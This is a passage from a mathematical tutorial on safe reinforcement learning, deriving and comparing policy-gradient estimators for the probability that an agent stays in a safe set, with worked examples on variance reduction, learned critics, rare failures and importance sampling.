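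For the drive towards the wall, the score is $X - \theta$, and the score method averages $\mathbb{1}(X<3)\,(X-\theta)$. Unsafe drives contribute zero to this average. Safe drives make up 84.1% of the total and are on average 0.29 metres shorter than $\theta$, so the average over all drives is −0.242, which is the correct derivative.

Discrete actions pose a second problem for the pathwise method, because a choice between neighbouring squares is not a differentiable function of $\theta$. The method also needs the derivatives of the dynamics, which the agent does not know. The score method avoids both problems, although its estimates can be noisy. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that it applies to both discrete and continuous variables. Replacing the indicator with a smooth function would make it differentiable for the pathwise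 method, but would also change the constraint.

### The direct derivation

The step from a single drive to a whole episode repeats the calculation for the expected return, with $G(\tau)$ in place of $R(\tau)$. Write $\psi_t$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)$, the score of the action at time $t$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_\tau G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[G\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\psi_t\right].$$

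$G(\tau)$ does not depend on $\theta$, because a given sequence of states is safe or unsafe whatever $\theta$ is. Only the probability of the episode has to be differentiated. The sum stops at $T-1$ because the agent draws its last action after reaching the last state. That action cannot affect $G$, and its expected contribution to the gradient is zero.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved this formula for an agent that starts in a safe state. In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues call the estimate from a single episode SPG-REINFORCE, where SPG stands for "safe policy gradient":

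$$\hat\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G] = G\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\psi_t.$$

To estimate the gradient, the program runs an episode and sets $G$ to 1 if every state was safe and 0 otherwise. The estimate is $G$ times the sum of the actions' scores. A safe episode therefore makes all its actions more likely, including risky ones that happened to end well. The average is still correct because the expected score is zero, so the gradient equals the covariance between $G$ and the sum of the scores. On average, an action becomes more likely only if it is more common in safe episodes than in episodes overall.

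This formula weights every action by the outcome of the entire episode, unlike the formula with the reward-to-go. Past rewards drop out of the reward-to-go formula because the return adds them to later rewards, but past safety stays in this one because it multiplies later safety. If the robot has touched a chair on its third move, its tenth move can no longer make the episode safe, so the score of the tenth move should have a weight of zero.

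Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version in which any bounded function of the episode can replace $G$. They also allow a separate baseline for each action, which may depend on everything that happened before the agent drew it. Their proof assumes that the score is continuous in $\theta$ and has a common bound for all states and actions. Gaussian policies with unbounded actions violate this assumption because the score grows with the action's distance from the mean. Such policies are common, and Chen and colleagues use one in their experiments. A weaker condition in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* covers them. It requires a single integrable function to bound the cost times the derivative of the probability density for all relevant values of $\theta$.

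The formula can fail if $\theta$ determines which actions are possible. Suppose that a vehicle draws its speed uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, and any speed below 1 is safe. At $\theta = 0.8$ the vehicle is certain to be safe, and a small change in $\theta$ doesn't alter that, so the true gradient is zero. The density is $1/\theta$ and the score is $-1/\theta$ at every speed, so the estimate is always −1.25. The score reflects the drop in density at existing speeds as $\theta$ rises, but not the new speeds added at the top of the range. The survey gives a similar example, in which the estimate is −½ and the true gradient is ½.

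### A two-step example

An agent starts in a safe state and acts twice. Each time it takes a risky action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a careful one otherwise. The risky action takes the agent out of the safe set with probability 0.1, and the careful action never does. Both steps share the parameter $\theta$, which is currently 0, so $p = 0.5$.

The agent stays safe in each step with probability $1 - 0.1p = 0.95$, and the safety probability is

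$$\mathbb{E}[G] = (1-0.1p)^2 = 0.95^2 = 0.9025.$$

Since $dp/d\theta = p(1-p) = 0.25$, direct differentiation gives

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}(1-0.1p)^2 = 2\times 0.95\times(-0.1)\times 0.25 = -0.0475.$$

This calculation uses the risk of 0.1, which a learning agent is not given, but the estimator uses only the actions and the outcome. The score is $1-p = 0.5$ for a risky action and $-p = -0.5$ for a careful one.

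| Actions | Probability | Probability of being safe | Sum of scores | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, risky | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.2025 |
| Risky, careful | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, risky | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, careful | 0.25 | 1 | −1 | −0.2500 |

The contributions sum to −0.0475, as they should, but a single episode gives an estimate of 1, 0 or −1. The estimates average to −0.0475 only because two careful actions end safely somewhat more often than two risky ones.

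Chen, Subramanian and Paternain tested the estimator on a simulated robot that had 20 steps to reach a goal among five round obstacles. They weighted the safety gradient by a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ and added it to the gradient of the return. With $\lambda = 6$, the robot learned to reach the goal safely within 40,000 episodes. Across values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 14, a larger multiplier produced a higher safety probability and a lower return. The slowest of these runs needed 2 million episodes. The experiment shows that the gradient is usable, but that it requires many episodes for a task with only two position coordinates and 20 steps. Chen and colleagues point out that zero estimates from unsafe episodes slow the method down.

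### The backward recursion

The proof by Chen, Subramanian and Paternain does not start from the probability of a whole episode. It works backwards from the end. Write $G_t$ for the product of the indicators from time $t$ to time $T$, so that $G_t = \mathbb{1}(S_t\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}})\,G_{t+1}$. The probability of being safe from time $t$ onwards, given the state before, is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid S_{t-1}] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid S_{t-1})\sum_s P(s\mid S_{t-1},a)\,\mathbb{1}(s\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}})\,\mathbb{E}[G_{t+1}\mid S_t=s].$$

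The parameters $\theta$ occur in two places. They govern the choice of action at time $t-1$, and they govern all later choices, which are inside the last expectation. The product rule yields a term for each, and the log-derivative identity turns the first back into an expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid S_{t-1}] = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_{t-1}\mid S_{t-1})\,\big|\,S_{t-1}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(S_t\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}})\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[G_{t+1}\mid S_t]\,\big|\,S_{t-1}\big].$$

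The second term contains the same kind of gradient one step later, so we can apply the equation to it again. Each application brings in the indicator of one more state. The indicators up to time $t$ multiplied by the product $G_{t+1}$ give $G_1$, which equals $G$ when the starting state is safe. The recursion stops at time $T$ because no later choices remain. The result is the expectation of $G$ times the sum of the scores, the same formula as before.

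In the two-step example, the last action keeps the agent safe with probability 0.95, and the derivative of this probability is −0.025. At the first step, the equation has two terms, each equal to $0.95\times(-0.025) = -0.02375$. In the term for the first action, 0.95 is the probability that the second step will be safe, while in the term for the second action, it is the probability that the first step was safe. The sum of the two terms is −0.0475.

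The recursive derivation is longer than the direct one and gives the same result. It closely follows the standard proof of the policy gradient theorem, as Chen, Subramanian and Paternain note. A third derivation uses the theorem itself.

### The policy gradient theorem with a safety flag

The safety flag $\xi_t$, which drops from 1 to 0 when the agent first leaves the safe set, lets us derive the gradient without a new proof. If we add the flag to the state and give the agent a single reward of $\xi_T$ at the end of the episode, the expected return is the safety probability, because $\xi_T = G$. The ordinary policy gradient formula then applies. Since the only reward comes at the end, every action has the same reward-to-go, $G$, and the result is SPG-REINFORCE.

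Charging the first-exit cost instead gives a different estimator of the same gradient. The rewards after the action at time $t$ then sum to

$$-\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}(\xi_{k-1}-\xi_k) = \xi_T-\xi_t = G-\xi_t.$$

This weight is −1 if the agent was still safe at time $t$ but left the safe set later, and 0 otherwise. In SPG-REINFORCE, only safe episodes contribute to the gradient estimate, whereas here only the actions that preceded the failure in unsafe episodes do. The two weights differ by $\xi_t$, which acts as a baseline because it is already fixed when the agent samples its action. The two estimates therefore have the same expected value but different variance.

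The flag is also relevant to the claim by Chen, Subramanian and Paternain that, to the best of their knowledge, their work is the first to provide explicit gradient expressions for probabilistic constraints. Their formula is a special case of the policy gradient theorem of 2000, and also of Williams's 1992 result for episodes with a single reward at the end. A special case could still count as new, though, if nobody had written it down before.

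However, Chow and colleagues had written down a very similar formula in 2015. They limited the probability that the total cost of an episode reaches a threshold $\alpha$. To get the gradient of this probability, they summed the gradients of the probabilities of all episodes whose cost reaches $\alpha$. If each unsafe state costs 1 and $\alpha$ is 1, these are exactly the unsafe episodes, and the sum is the gradient of $1-\mathbb{E}[G]$, which is the 2022 formula with the opposite sign. Chow and colleagues also proved, for finitely many states and actions, that an algorithm based on this gradient converges to a locally optimal policy. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain cite this work in their introduction but do not compare the two gradients.

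*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* traces the score method behind the formula to the 1960s, when one of its first uses was the design of stable nuclear reactors. Mestres and colleagues present their general gradient as a direct consequence of an identity that Peter Glynn published in 1990. They note that this gradient reduces to the formula of Chen and colleagues for the joint chance constraint.

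The claim to the first explicit expression is therefore wrong, but the 2022 paper did state the gradient for safe sets in continuous spaces when related work used a lower bound on the safety probability or approximated the gradient. The same construction has since appeared in other settings. For example, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) combines violation indicators with scores to limit the probability that a discounted cost exceeds a budget.

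### Weighting each action by the chance of staying safe

SPG-REINFORCE ignores the difference between an episode that failed on its first step and one that failed on its last. In the second case, most of the actions were compatible with safety. A second form of the gradient uses this information. Split the safety indicator at time $t$ into past and future:

$$G = \xi_t\,G_{t+1}.$$

Now condition on the history up to and including the action $A_t$. The flag $\xi_t$ and the score of $A_t$ are then known, and only $G_{t+1}$ is still random. If the policy depends only on the current state, the Markov property makes the mean of $G_{t+1}$ a function of the current state, the action and the time:

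$$q_t(s,a) = \mathbb{P}\big(S_{t+1},\dots,S_T \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \,\big|\, S_t=s,\,A_t=a\big).$$

Replacing $G_{t+1}$ by its mean does not change the overall expectation, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\xi_t\,q_t(S_t,A_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\right].$$

Chen and colleagues call the corresponding single-episode estimate SPG-Actor-Critic. In reinforcement learning, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned function that evaluates the policy's actions. The critic here is a safety critic, which estimates $q_t$. The formula again follows from the policy gradient theorem, because $\xi_t\,q_t(s,a)$ is the expected reward-to-go in the process with the flag.

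Each action's weight is now zero if the agent has already failed, and otherwise the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the agent fails on step 15, its earlier actions still contribute to the gradient.

In the two-step example, a careful first action leaves a probability of 0.95 of staying safe to the end, and a risky one leaves $0.9\times0.95 = 0.855$. The first step therefore contributes

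$$0.5\times0.5\times0.855 - 0.5\times0.5\times0.95 = -0.02375.$$

At the second step the probabilities are 1 and 0.9, and the agent is still safe with probability 0.95. The contribution is $0.95\times(0.25\times0.9-0.25\times1)$, which is again −0.02375, so the total is −0.0475.

These probabilities are unknown in practice, so Chen and colleagues fit the critic by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and the observed value of $G_{t+1}$, which is 1 or 0. The best possible fit is the conditional mean, which equals the required probability. However, an error in the critic can bias the SPG-Actor-Critic gradient estimate in every episode, whereas the SPG-REINFORCE estimate has the correct mean without using any learned quantity.

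### What the weights have to take into account

Pulling $\xi_t$ out of the expectation requires conditioning on the history, or at least on the flag, which is added because $S_t$ and $A_t$ generally do not determine the earlier states. The proof by Chen and colleagues conditions only on $S_t$ and $A_t$ and treats the earlier states as determined by them. The formula is still correct, because conditioning on the full history justifies it. Conditioning on $S_t$ and $A_t$ alone is also possible, but it replaces $\xi_t$ with the probability that the past was safe given the current state, which the agent would have to estimate.

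Checking only whether the current state is safe can cause a significant error in the gradient. In a 20-step version of the example, where an agent that has left the safe set can return and the actions and risk are the same at every step, the safety probability is $0.95^{20}$, about 0.36, and its gradient is $20\times0.95^{19}\times(-0.025)$, about −0.19. With the indicator of the current state in place of the flag, the formula gives about −0.31, because it continues to reward safe behaviour in episodes that have already failed. All 20 steps count equally in the true gradient, but in the incorrect gradient the last step counts about two and a half times as much as the first. If early and late actions depended on different parameters, the incorrect gradient would point in the wrong direction.

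The critic also needs the remaining time as an input. In the 20-step example, the agent has a probability of $0.95^{19}$, or 0.38, of staying safe after a careful first action. After a careful last action the probability is 1, even if the state and action are the same. A policy that takes the flag as an input may become reckless after a failure. The chance of future safety from a given state then depends on whether a failure has occurred, so the critic must either take the flag as an input too or train only on steps at which the agent was still safe.

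Lu and Yi prove a corresponding result for costs with a budget. If costs are rounded to a grid and the policy depends on the state, the remaining budget and the time, then the probability of a future violation depends on the history only through these three quantities. For a safe set, the flag replaces the budget, because the first unsafe state uses up the whole budget.

A critic that does not take time as an input can still give the correct expected gradient if the policy also ignores time and the critic's value for each state and action is the average of $q_t$ over the visits that the current policy makes while still safe. In the two-step example, these averages are 0.974 for the careful action and 0.877 for the risky one, and they again give an expected gradient of −0.0475. A critic with few parameters will usually not match all of these averages.

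The critic that Chen and colleagues used in their navigation task has two learned parameters and one input, the distance to the nearest obstacle:

$$\hat{\mathbb{P}} = \text{sigmoid}\big(H_1(\min_i d_i - H_2)\big).$$

The sigmoid keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, and the fitted function increases with the distance to the obstacle. At a given distance, the estimate is the same at every time step, whether the robot is moving toward the obstacle or away from it. The distance must be measured after the move for the estimate to carry any information about the action. If it were measured before the move, the weight would be fixed before the robot sampled its action, and the expected gradient would be zero.

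## Variance of the gradient estimate and how to reduce it

SPG-REINFORCE gives the correct safety gradient on average, but a single episode reveals little about it. In the two-step example, where the agent twice chooses between a risky and a careful action with equal probability, the gradient is −0.0475, while the estimate from one episode is 1, 0 or −1. It is 1 with probability 0.2025 and −1 with probability 0.25, so its variance is

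$$0.2025 + 0.25 - 0.0475^2 \approx 0.450.$$

Averaging over $N$ independent episodes divides the variance by $N$. For a problem with one parameter and two steps, the program needs about 20,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

One way to handle noisy gradient estimates is to use larger batches or smaller steps. In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2021) use bounds on the variance to choose the batch size and step size so that, with high probability, no update lowers the expected return. Their algorithm is also called SPG, but it has no safe set, and any danger has to be included in the reward. The methods below instead reduce the variance itself.

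### Where the noise comes from

Unsafe episodes contribute nothing to SPG-REINFORCE, because $G$ is 0. In the 20-step version of the example, the safety probability is 0.36, so the program discards 64% of its episodes. (A sliding-window constraint, which the next section covers, avoids some of this waste by changing the requirement.)

Safe episodes contribute the sum of all their scores, and this sum grows noisier with the horizon. Each score $\psi_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)$ has mean zero given everything that happened before it, so scores at different times are uncorrelated and their mean squares add up:

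$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\psi_t\right\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\psi_t\rVert^2.$$

In the example, each score has a mean square of 0.25, so their sum has a mean square of 0.5 after two steps, 5 after 20 and 50 after 200. If the episode gets longer while the overall failure probability stays the same, each action accounts for a smaller share of the risk, and the gradient stays about the same size. The number of episodes needed to estimate it therefore grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

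A safer policy makes the problem worse. When nearly every episode is safe, $G$ is nearly always 1, and most estimates are just sums of scores, which average to zero. The rare failures determine the gradient, but SPG-REINFORCE gives them zero weight.

### Subtracting a baseline

Write $S_\tau$ for the sum of the scores in episode $\tau$. Since every score has mean zero, $\mathbb{E}[b\,S_\tau]=0$ for any constant $b$. Subtracting $b\,S_\tau$ from the estimate therefore leaves its mean unchanged:

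$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\big[(G-b)\,S_\tau\big].$$

With $b=1$, the weight $G-b$ is 0 for a safe episode and −1 for an unsafe one, so only failures contribute to the estimate. Each failure makes the actions the agent took less likely. In the two-step example, a failure after one risky and one careful action also contributes nothing, because the two scores cancel. A failure after two risky actions gives an estimate of −1 and has probability $0.25\times0.19 = 0.0475$. The variance is $0.0475-0.0475^2$, or about 0.045, a tenth of the variance without a baseline.

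The best constant minimises $\mathbb{E}[(G-b)^2\lVert S_\tau\rVert^2]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[G\,\lVert S_\tau\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S_\tau\rVert^2\big]}.$$

The best baseline, $b^\star$, is the safety probability with extra weight on episodes that have large scores. In the example it is 0.905, and the plain safety probability of 0.9025 does almost as well, with a variance of about 0.041. The variance is a parabola in $b$ with its minimum at $b^\star$, so a baseline of 1 gives lower variance than no baseline exactly when $b^\star$ exceeds one half. Early in training, when most episodes fail, a baseline of 1 can increase the variance. A running average of $G$ over past episodes adjusts as the policy changes. Averaging over the current batch of $N$ episodes instead lets each episode affect its own baseline, which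 multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/N$. Leaving each episode out of its own baseline avoids this shrinkage.

A baseline can also differ from action to action, provided that its value is settled before the agent draws the action. The safety flag $\xi_t$ qualifies. Subtracting it gives the estimator based on the first-exit cost, which does not blame actions that came after the failure. Its variance in the example is about 0.033. A more informed choice is $\xi_t\,v_t(S_t)$, where

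$$v_t(s) = \mathbb{P}\big(S_{t+1},\dots,S_T\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}\mid S_t=s\big)$$

is the probability of remaining safe from the current state, before the agent has chosen an action. The weight on each score is then the difference between the outcome and what the current state led one to expect. This lowers the variance to about 0.030. The program has to learn $v_t$, but errors in it cannot bias the gradient, because any function of the state has the same zero effect on the mean.

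The table compares the estimators when the episode continues after a failure, so the agent always acts twice. The last column gives the number of episodes needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

| Weight on the score of action $A_t$ | Variance | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ (SPG-REINFORCE) | 0.450 | 20,000 |
| $\xi_t q_t$ with an exact critic (SPG-Actor-Critic) | 0.419 | 18,600 |
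| $G-1$ | 0.045 | 2,000 |
| $G-0.9025$ | 0.041 | 1,800 |
| $G-\xi_t$ | 0.033 | 1,500 |
| $G-\xi_t v_t$ | 0.030 | 1,300 |
| $\xi_t(q_t-v_t)$ with an exact critic | 0.00003 | 2 |

An exact critic alone removes only 7% of the variance. While the agent is still safe, it replaces weights of 0 or 1 with weights between 0.855 and 1. The part of the weight that both actions share still adds variance, but it doesn't change the expected gradient because the scores average to zero. Subtracting $v_t$ removes this shared part. At the first step, the risky action then has a weight of $0.855-0.9025=-0.0475$ and a score of 0.5, and the careful action has a weight of $0.0475$ and a score of −0.5. Both products are −0.02375, so the first step adds no variance. The small remaining variance comes from the 5% of episodes in which the agent fails before its second action.

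### The variance theorem of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues support SPG-Actor-Critic with a theorem about variance, their Theorem 3. It compares the sums of the weights in the two estimators:

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}G, \qquad Y = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\xi_t\,q_t(S_t,A_t).$$

The theorem states that $\mathrm{var}[X] > \mathrm{var}[Y]$. The proof rests on the fact that $\xi_t q_t$ is the conditional mean of $G$ given the history up to the action at time $t$. Call it $M_t$. The means of $X$ and $Y$ are equal, so it is enough to compare their mean squares, which are sums of $\mathbb{E}[G^2]$ and of $\mathbb{E}[M_tM_u]$ over all pairs of times. For $t\le u$, the history at time $u$ includes the history at time $t$, and averaging over what happens between the two times gives $\mathbb{E}[M_tM_u]=\mathbb{E}[M_t^2]$. Each pair then contributes the difference

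$$\mathbb{E}[G^2]-\mathbb{E}[M_t^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{var}(G\mid\text{history up to }A_t)\big]\ge 0.$$

The proof shows that one variance is at least as large as the other, not that it is strictly larger, because the two are equal when, for example, the policy is certain to be safe. The larger limitation is that $X$ and $Y$ omit the scores. Chen and colleagues admit this and say that their claim that SPG-Actor-Critic has the lower variance is only an intuition.

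The omission matters in the two-step example, where the variance of the summed weights falls from 0.352 to 0.052 but the variance of the gradient estimate falls only from 0.450 to 0.419. In other problems, the variance of the gradient estimate rises. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a walkway three squares wide and takes two sideways steps. Each step goes left or right with probability ½, independently of the other, and the same parameter sets the probabilities for both steps. The score is 1 for a step to the right and −1 for a step to the left. The robot falls off if it steps the same way twice, so an episode is safe only if the two steps go in opposite directions.

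In a safe episode the two scores cancel, and in an unsafe one $G$ is 0, so the SPG-REINFORCE estimate is 0 in every episode and its variance is 0. The estimate is also correct, because the safety probability $2p(1-p)$ has its maximum at $p=½$, where the derivative is zero.

SPG-Actor-Critic with an exact critic gives the first action a weight of ½, whichever way the robot steps. The second action has a weight of 1 if the robot steps back and 0 if it falls off. After a first step to the right, the estimate is $½-1=-½$ if the robot steps back and $½+0=½$ if it falls off. After a first step to the left, the signs are reversed. The estimate is ½ or −½ with equal probability, so its variance rises from 0 to ¼. The theorem still holds, because the variance of the summed weights falls from 1 to ¼.

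The cause is that the critic gives the two scores different weights, whereas SPG-REINFORCE multiplies both by the same number, which lets them cancel. Subtracting $v_t$ does not restore the cancellation, and the variance remains ¼. A constant baseline of 1 raises the variance to 2, because each fall gives an estimate of 2 or −2. Such exact cancellations are unusual, but because they can occur, a critic or a baseline is not guaranteed to reduce the variance. The program can measure the variance of several estimators on the same batch of episodes and use the results to choose between them.

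### The bias of a learned critic

The table assumes an exact critic, whereas a real program has to learn one. Let the learned critic be $\hat q_t = q_t+e_t$, where $e_t$ is its error. The expected gradient is then off by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\xi_t\,e_t(S_t,A_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\right].$$

A critic error that depends only on the state and the time acts as a baseline, so a critic that is too optimistic by 0.05 for every action still gives the correct expected gradient. Errors that differ between actions can bias it. At the second step of the example, the true probabilities are 0.9 for the risky action and 1 for the careful one. If the critic's inputs do not distinguish the two actions and it assigns 0.95 to both, the second step contributes nothing to the expected gradient, which is then half as large as it should be. More episodes do not correct this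 unless they also improve the critic.

The navigation experiment of Chen and colleagues may show such a bias. They trained a robot with each estimator and adjusted the multiplier until 95% of the episodes were safe. The multiplier settled near 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and near 10 with SPG-Actor-Critic, although the returns were similar. When training settles, the gradient of the return cancels out the safety gradient times the multiplier. If both runs ended at similar policies, the critic must have overestimated the safety gradient by about a factor of two. That is plausible for a critic that uses only the distance to the nearest obstacle, but the two policies may also have differed. Because the multiplier responds to observed failures and not to the critic, it can compensate for a gradient of the wrong size but not for one that points in the wrong direction.

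A biased critic can still be useful. In a simulated moon landing with a speed limit and a required safety probability of 95%, SPG-REINFORCE averaged 93.3% over ten runs, while SPG-Actor-Critic averaged 95.3% and varied least between runs. Chen and colleagues see the steadier training in their navigation task as confirmation of Theorem 3, but that theorem assumes an exact critic and omits the scores. Neither of their formulas includes a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a simple baseline would have achieved without the risk of bias.

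Failures can also distort a critic by removing data. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines agents that learn to reach goals from records of which states they later visited, in tasks where a failure ends the episode. Because the records contain only futures that took place, the critic learns which goals the agent tends to reach if it survives, but not how much of the future the failures cut off. It therefore systematically overestimates the chance of reaching a goal. Two corrections for the missing probability improved both survival and success in navigation and locomotion tasks. This critic estimates goal-reaching rather than safety, but a safety critic trained only on episodes that ran to the end would make a similar error.

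The estimator $G-\xi_t v_t$ avoids the problem by using the learned function only as a baseline. In the example, its variance is a thousand times that of the exact critic with a baseline, but it stays unbiased no matter how inaccurate the learned function is.

### When failures are rare

Under a strict safety requirement, the program may run many episodes before a failure occurs. At $\delta = 0.0001$, a policy that just meets the constraint fails about once in 10,000 episodes, so it takes about a million episodes to collect a hundred failures. The estimated failure probability then has a standard error of about 10% of its value. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036, or about one in 2,800 simulated runs, for a controller of the four-legged robot Go2. At that rate, a hundred failures take about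 280,000 simulated runs, and a test of 50 runs on a real robot would probably contain none.

When failures are rare, the number of episodes needed to estimate the gradient depends heavily on the baseline. If the risky action in the two-step example fails with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the failure probability is about 0.0001 and the gradient is about −0.00005. Without a baseline, the variance stays near 0.5, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 20 billion episodes. With a baseline of 1, the variance falls to about 0.00005, and 2 million episodes are enough. In general, the gradient shrinks in proportion to $\delta$, so the number of episodes needed grows like $1/\delta^2$ if the variance stays constant and like $1/\delta$ if the variance also shrinks in proportion to $\delta$.

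Even with a good baseline, only failures are informative. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that when the constraint is on the average cost over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, a batch of $N$ episodes has an effective size of $\varepsilon N$.

An exact critic with a state-dependent baseline would solve the problem, because the gradient estimate would then need hardly any episodes. But to compare the two actions, the critic would have to distinguish a survival probability of 0.9999 from one of 1. An error of 0.0002 in either estimate could reverse the direction of the update. The program can learn the difference between the actions only from failures, so the critic needs the same rare data as the gradient estimate.

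### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent during training and corrects for this with weights. The program runs a behaviour policy $\beta$, which fails more often than the current policy $\pi_\theta$. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of an episode under $\beta$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_\tau p_\beta(\tau)\,\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}\,(G-1)\,S_\tau = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[W\,(G-1)\,S_\tau\big], \qquad W = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)}{\beta(A_t\mid S_t)}.$$

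The transition probabilities appear in both $p_\theta$ and $p_\beta$ and cancel, so computing the weight $W$ doesn't require knowing the dynamics. The formula requires $\beta$ to give a positive probability to every action that $\pi_\theta$ might take on the way to a failure.

A failure at time $K$ depends only on the actions before $K$. The weight and the sum of scores can therefore both stop there, which removes unnecessary factors:

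$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\beta\left[(1-G)\left(\prod_{t=0}^{K-1}\frac{\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)}{\beta(A_t\mid S_t)}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\right].$$

This shortcut resembles per-decision importance sampling for ordinary returns. According to *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), that method reduces variance by using the fact that earlier rewards cannot depend on later decisions.

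With $\beta=\pi_\theta$, the second formula has a variance of 0.033 in the original two-step example, as in the table. The variance falls to 0.012 if the behaviour policy takes the risky action with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, and rises to 0.62 if that probability is 0.1. At 0.1, the few failures whose scores do not cancel have weights of 5 or 25.

In long episodes the weights can explode even if the two policies differ only slightly. Suppose that $\pi_\theta$ chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5 and $\beta$ chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The mean of the weight is always 1, but its mean square grows by a factor of

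$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.6}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.4}\approx1.042$$

per step. After 20 steps the mean square is 2.3, and after 200 steps it is about 3,500. Most episodes then have tiny weights, and a few with huge weights dominate the average.

With continuous actions, importance weights can have infinite variance after a single step. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two normal distributions that have the same mean. The weights have infinite variance if the target policy's standard deviation is at least $\sqrt2$ times the behaviour policy's, because the behaviour policy then draws extreme actions too rarely and the weights that compensate are too large. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) cites a warning by the statistician Art Owen that importance sampling can produce infinite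 variance where ordinary sampling would have finite variance. The search for a good sampling distribution can also fail at the start, because the program has nothing to learn from until it observes some failures.

A defensive mixture limits the damage. At the start of each episode, the program uses the current policy with probability $\alpha$ and the riskier one otherwise. The correct weight is then

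$$W = \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\alpha\,p_\theta(\tau)+(1-\alpha)\,p_\beta(\tau)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=½$, no weight exceeds 2, so the mean square of the gradient estimate is at most twice what it would be under ordinary sampling, even if $\beta$ is chosen badly. A good choice of $\beta$ can reduce it by a much larger factor. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to keep weights bounded while certifying that a failure probability is low.

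The ideal distribution for estimating the failure probability is the current one restricted to failing episodes. Every episode would then have the same weight, the failure probability itself, and the estimate would have no variance. Sampling from this distribution requires the probability of a later failure from every state, which a safety critic estimates. The method in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the rare-event probability as a value function and learns to shift the transitions toward the ideal distribution. Using a critic to guide sampling is safer than using it inside the gradient formula, because errors in the critic increase the variance but cause no bias, as long as the weights are correct and all relevant episodes remain possible.

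### Rare events in simulators

A riskier policy does not help much if failures come from the environment, for example from gusts of wind. In a simulator, the programmer can make such events more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) assumes a known probability $\varepsilon$ that a rare event strikes at a given step, independently of the agent's action. The simulator uses a higher probability $\hat\varepsilon$. A step with an event gets the weight $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$, and a step without one gets $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$. The algorithm needs no other knowledge of the dynamics. It adjusts $\hat\varepsilon$ during learning until the share of rare events in the sample matches their share in the value it is estimating.

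One of their tests used a telecommunications network of ten cities joined by nine links in a tree, so any broken link cut off part of the traffic. Each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm raised the daily probability of a failure somewhere in the network from under 1% to 15.5%, as if each link failed every 54 days. Its estimates converged quickly, while those of the standard method varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

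Frank and colleagues estimated the value of a fixed policy, not a gradient. Their method is simple to extend to gradients because the event probabilities do not contain $\theta$. The scores stay the same, and the program multiplies each episode's contribution by its event weights. But the choice of $\hat\varepsilon$ needs care. Suppose a robot walks for 100 steps, slips with probability 0.001 at each step and falls at the end if it has slipped. If the simulator raises the slip probability to $\hat\varepsilon = 0.01$, an episode with one slip has a weight of $0.1\times(0.999/0.99)^{99}$, or about 0.24. If it raises the probability to 0.1, the weight is about 307, because an episode with only one slip is now very unusual in the simulator.

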